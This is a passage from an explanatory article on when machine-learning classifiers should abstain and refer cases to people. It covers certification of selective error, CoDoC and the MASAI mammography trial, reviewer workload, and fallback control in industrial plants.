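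SPROUT doesn't need access to the internals of the classifier it wraps, but most of its measures need training data, so a hospital that buys a closed product would have to supply its own data. Some measures also require heavy computation, which Zoppi and colleagues acknowledge could be an obstacle in systems with tight deadlines.

A simpler method, described in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024), averages a network's output probabilities over all its correct predictions of a class. It then measures how far each wrong prediction of that class lies from the average. The smallest of these distances is the threshold, and any new case at least that far from the average is referred to a person.

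The method aims to accept only correct predictions, but a new error can be closer than all the known ones. If a developer knows of 99 errors for a class and the next error comes from the same population, that error has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest. Sikar and colleagues' network for handwritten digits made about 970 errors on its 60,000 training images, or about 97 per digit. So even if new errors resemble the old ones, the method would accept about 1% of them.

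### Certifying the selective error

To certify that the selective error is below a limit, a developer can test the classifier as for any other failure-rate claim, but count only the cases it decides. The developer must fix the check and its threshold before the test. With n decided cases, E errors and a limit of α, the classifier gets the certificate if

P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E) ≤ 0.05,

where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent cases if each has a probability α of being wrong. In other words, a classifier exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of doing this well.

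A good classifier can fail to get a certificate because there are too few cases. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails* how many are needed. If the limit on selective error is 10% and the classifier's true selective error is 5%, it may make at most 11 errors in 179 decided cases, and it has about an 80% chance of staying within that number.

Certifying each group separately requires far more data. If there are 50 groups and the chance of granting any false certificate must stay below 5%, each group's test can have only a 0.1% chance of passing a classifier that is at the limit. The table shows how many decided cases each group needs for an 80% chance of a certificate.

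| Groups | True selective error | Cases needed per group | Cases needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The last row needs so many cases because 9% is hard to distinguish from the 10% limit. Suppose a company wants certificates for 50 hospitals, and one has only 200 labelled patients. That hospital will probably not get a certificate even if the classifier is right about 95% of the patients it decides there. Under Priye and colleagues' procedure, the classifier would then have to abstain on every patient at that hospital, although the missing certificate would not mean that the classifier is bad.

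Priye and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven types and is right 86% of the time. With a 20% limit on selective error, a single certificate let the network classify all cases, while separate certificates for the seven types let it classify 72%. With a 10% limit, these shares fell to 52% with the single certificate and 46% with separate ones.

Combining groups makes certificates easier to get, but Priye and colleagues advise keeping groups separate where the law or fairness requires it. They also found that developers can often certify more cases by giving more of the permitted 5% to groups that are close to passing.

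### Learning when the doctor does better

Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for referral treats every referral alike, but doctors are better at some cases than others. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) describes CoDoC, a Google program that learns when to refer a case to a doctor.

CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the diagnostic AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. If the aim is simply to get as many cases right as possible, it refers a case with score s when

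P(doctor is right | s) > P(AI is right | s).

Developers can also give more weight to missed disease or to false alarms. CoDoC typically accepts very low and very high scores and refers the cases in between. Few past patients with the disease have any particular score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates over nearby scores. Without smoothing, many different thresholds can fit the past cases equally well but work differently on new patients.

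The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. In England, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Radiologists without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

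When set to reduce false alarms, CoDoC did better than the AI and the radiologists on both measures and needed about two thirds fewer human readings. Based on the specificities, it produced about a fifth fewer false alarms than the radiologists, although the paper's summary reports 25% fewer.

In a smaller American test, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. But the sensitivity estimate comes from only about 30 women with cancer, so it is very uncertain.

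CoDoC also improved specificity for three of five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Referral can help only if the score identifies cases where the doctor does better than the AI. For the other two systems, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no way of using the score to choose between AI and doctor could have significantly improved the results.

These results come from old records. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), two of the developers call the work "purely theoretical" and say they did not test it in real clinics. The doctors whose opinions CoDoC used had read all kinds of cases, and they might perform differently if they saw only the cases that are difficult for an AI.

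### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram and an AI score determined whether a second radiologist read it too. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were about 7% of the total. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram.

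The main question was how many interval cancers each group would have. These are cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them, either before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
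|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its goal without showing that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had higher sensitivity, with 44% fewer readings.

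The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sending the right cases to a second reader, because radiologists in the AI group could also see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Other trials suggest that how AI and radiologists are combined matters. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a trial called ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found only about 4% more cancers.

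MASAI used one AI product and one manufacturer's mammography machines at four sites in southwest Sweden. The results may also differ between types of cancer. Radiologists in the AI group found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Over-reliance and workload

When a model abstains and a doctor takes the case, the doctor's opinion is less useful if it simply follows the model's. Kompa and colleagues say that the doctor could still see the model's answer after it abstains. That answer is especially likely to be wrong, however, so it would be safer to show it only after the doctor has formed an opinion. In MASAI, radiologists were supposed to read each image before turning on the AI's marks, although they could see its score from the start.

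Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, hoping that low scores would lead to fewer false alarms and high scores to fewer missed cancers. The radiologists did not follow the AI blindly. They were told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them. The published results don't show how often a low score led a radiologist reading alone to dismiss a real cancer.

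Referral also requires enough people to review the cases. Suppose a clinic takes 200 retinal scans a day, its classifier refers 15% of them, and a specialist spends 10 minutes on each referral, for a total of five hours a day. If the clinic buys a new scanner and the referral rate rises to 60%, the reviews will take 20 hours a day. The extra referrals would be appropriate, but the clinic would need more specialists or patients would have to wait. That pressure may tempt staff to loosen the referral threshold when the classifier is least reliable.

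### When the plant can't wait

In industrial control, there may be no time to ask anyone. Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous 90 seconds after its cooling fails. The valve that cuts off the feed takes 5 seconds to close, which leaves 85 seconds to recognise the problem and decide what to do. An operator who needs ten minutes to investigate can't help, so an abstention has to trigger an automatic response. That response can't rely on the classifier, because if the classifier abstains and sends no new command, the valve may stay where it is.

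One possible response to an abstention is to put the plant in a safe state, usually by shutting it down. But some machines can't reach a safe state immediately. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient.

If shutdown is the only alternative to carrying on, abstaining leads to the same action as a prediction of "dangerous", so Chow's rule no longer offers a third option. Every unnecessary abstention is then a false alarm. A classifier that checks a reactor once a minute makes about 526,000 decisions a year. If it abstained on 1 in 10,000, it would abstain about 53 times. Many of these abstentions would probably occur close together, but they could still cause several shutdowns.

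The number of needless shutdowns worth accepting depends on the plant's other protection. In the earlier example, the cooling fails once in 10 years, and an explosion would be as bad as 1,000 needless shutdowns. Without protection, the expected harm from explosions equals that of 100 needless shutdowns a year. With a conventional trip that fails once in 1,000 demands, it equals that of 0.1 a year. So even if the classifier prevented every remaining explosion, adding it would be worth at most one needless shutdown every 10 years. Shutting down and restarting can also be dangerous, because temperatures and pressures change quickly and staff do unusual work by hand.

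Abstaining is much less disruptive when a fallback controller can take over. If a simpler program takes over the cooling of a data centre, the company may lose only some energy savings, so the learned system can abstain whenever there is doubt. But the fallback must be able to recover from any state the learned system leaves. If a learned controller has brought a reactor to within a degree of its temperature limit, a simple controller may not be able to cool it in time. Engineers therefore have to keep the learned controller within a range from which the fallback can always recover.

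Robotics researchers have tried to guarantee a limit on how often such a warning system fails. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) gives upper bounds on the rates of missed failures and false alarms, and shows that reducing one type of error generally increases the other. The bounds were close to the error rates in 20,000 simulated environments. The researchers also ran 15 trials with a real robot in each of two settings, but even if all 15 predictions in a setting were correct, they would only support an error rate below about 18%.

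*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses conformal prediction to guarantee the share of failures that a detector catches. A plant would also need a limit on false alarms, because a detector that always raised the alarm would catch every failure.

### Confident errors

Abstention lowers the error rate among the decisions that remain, but it doesn't provide assurance about each one. In the example with 10,000 cases, the 1.2% error rate is still an average. The 100 errors that got through had passed the same check as the 8,400 correct answers, so a patient with an accepted result can't tell whether hers is correct.

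As with average accuracy, the remaining errors may be concentrated in one group. If the check accepted most scans from Patient B's make of scanner, the classifier would look safer, but the check would not protect the patients who most needed a referral.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined how the AI used for breast screening in MASAI scores different cancers. The AI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the other 55% would have gone to a single radiologist. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but still only 44.5% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers may have been invisible at screening, so a second radiologist would not necessarily have found them.

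Someone has to check a sample of the accepted cases to find confident errors, and this can be slow. Priye and colleagues simulated a change in a program that sorts users' requests. They did this by turning some of the program's confident correct answers into errors. When the change affected 2.5% of these answers, a monitoring system detected it within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. When it affected 10%, recalibrating on new labelled cases could not produce a certificate, so the program had to abstain on everything.
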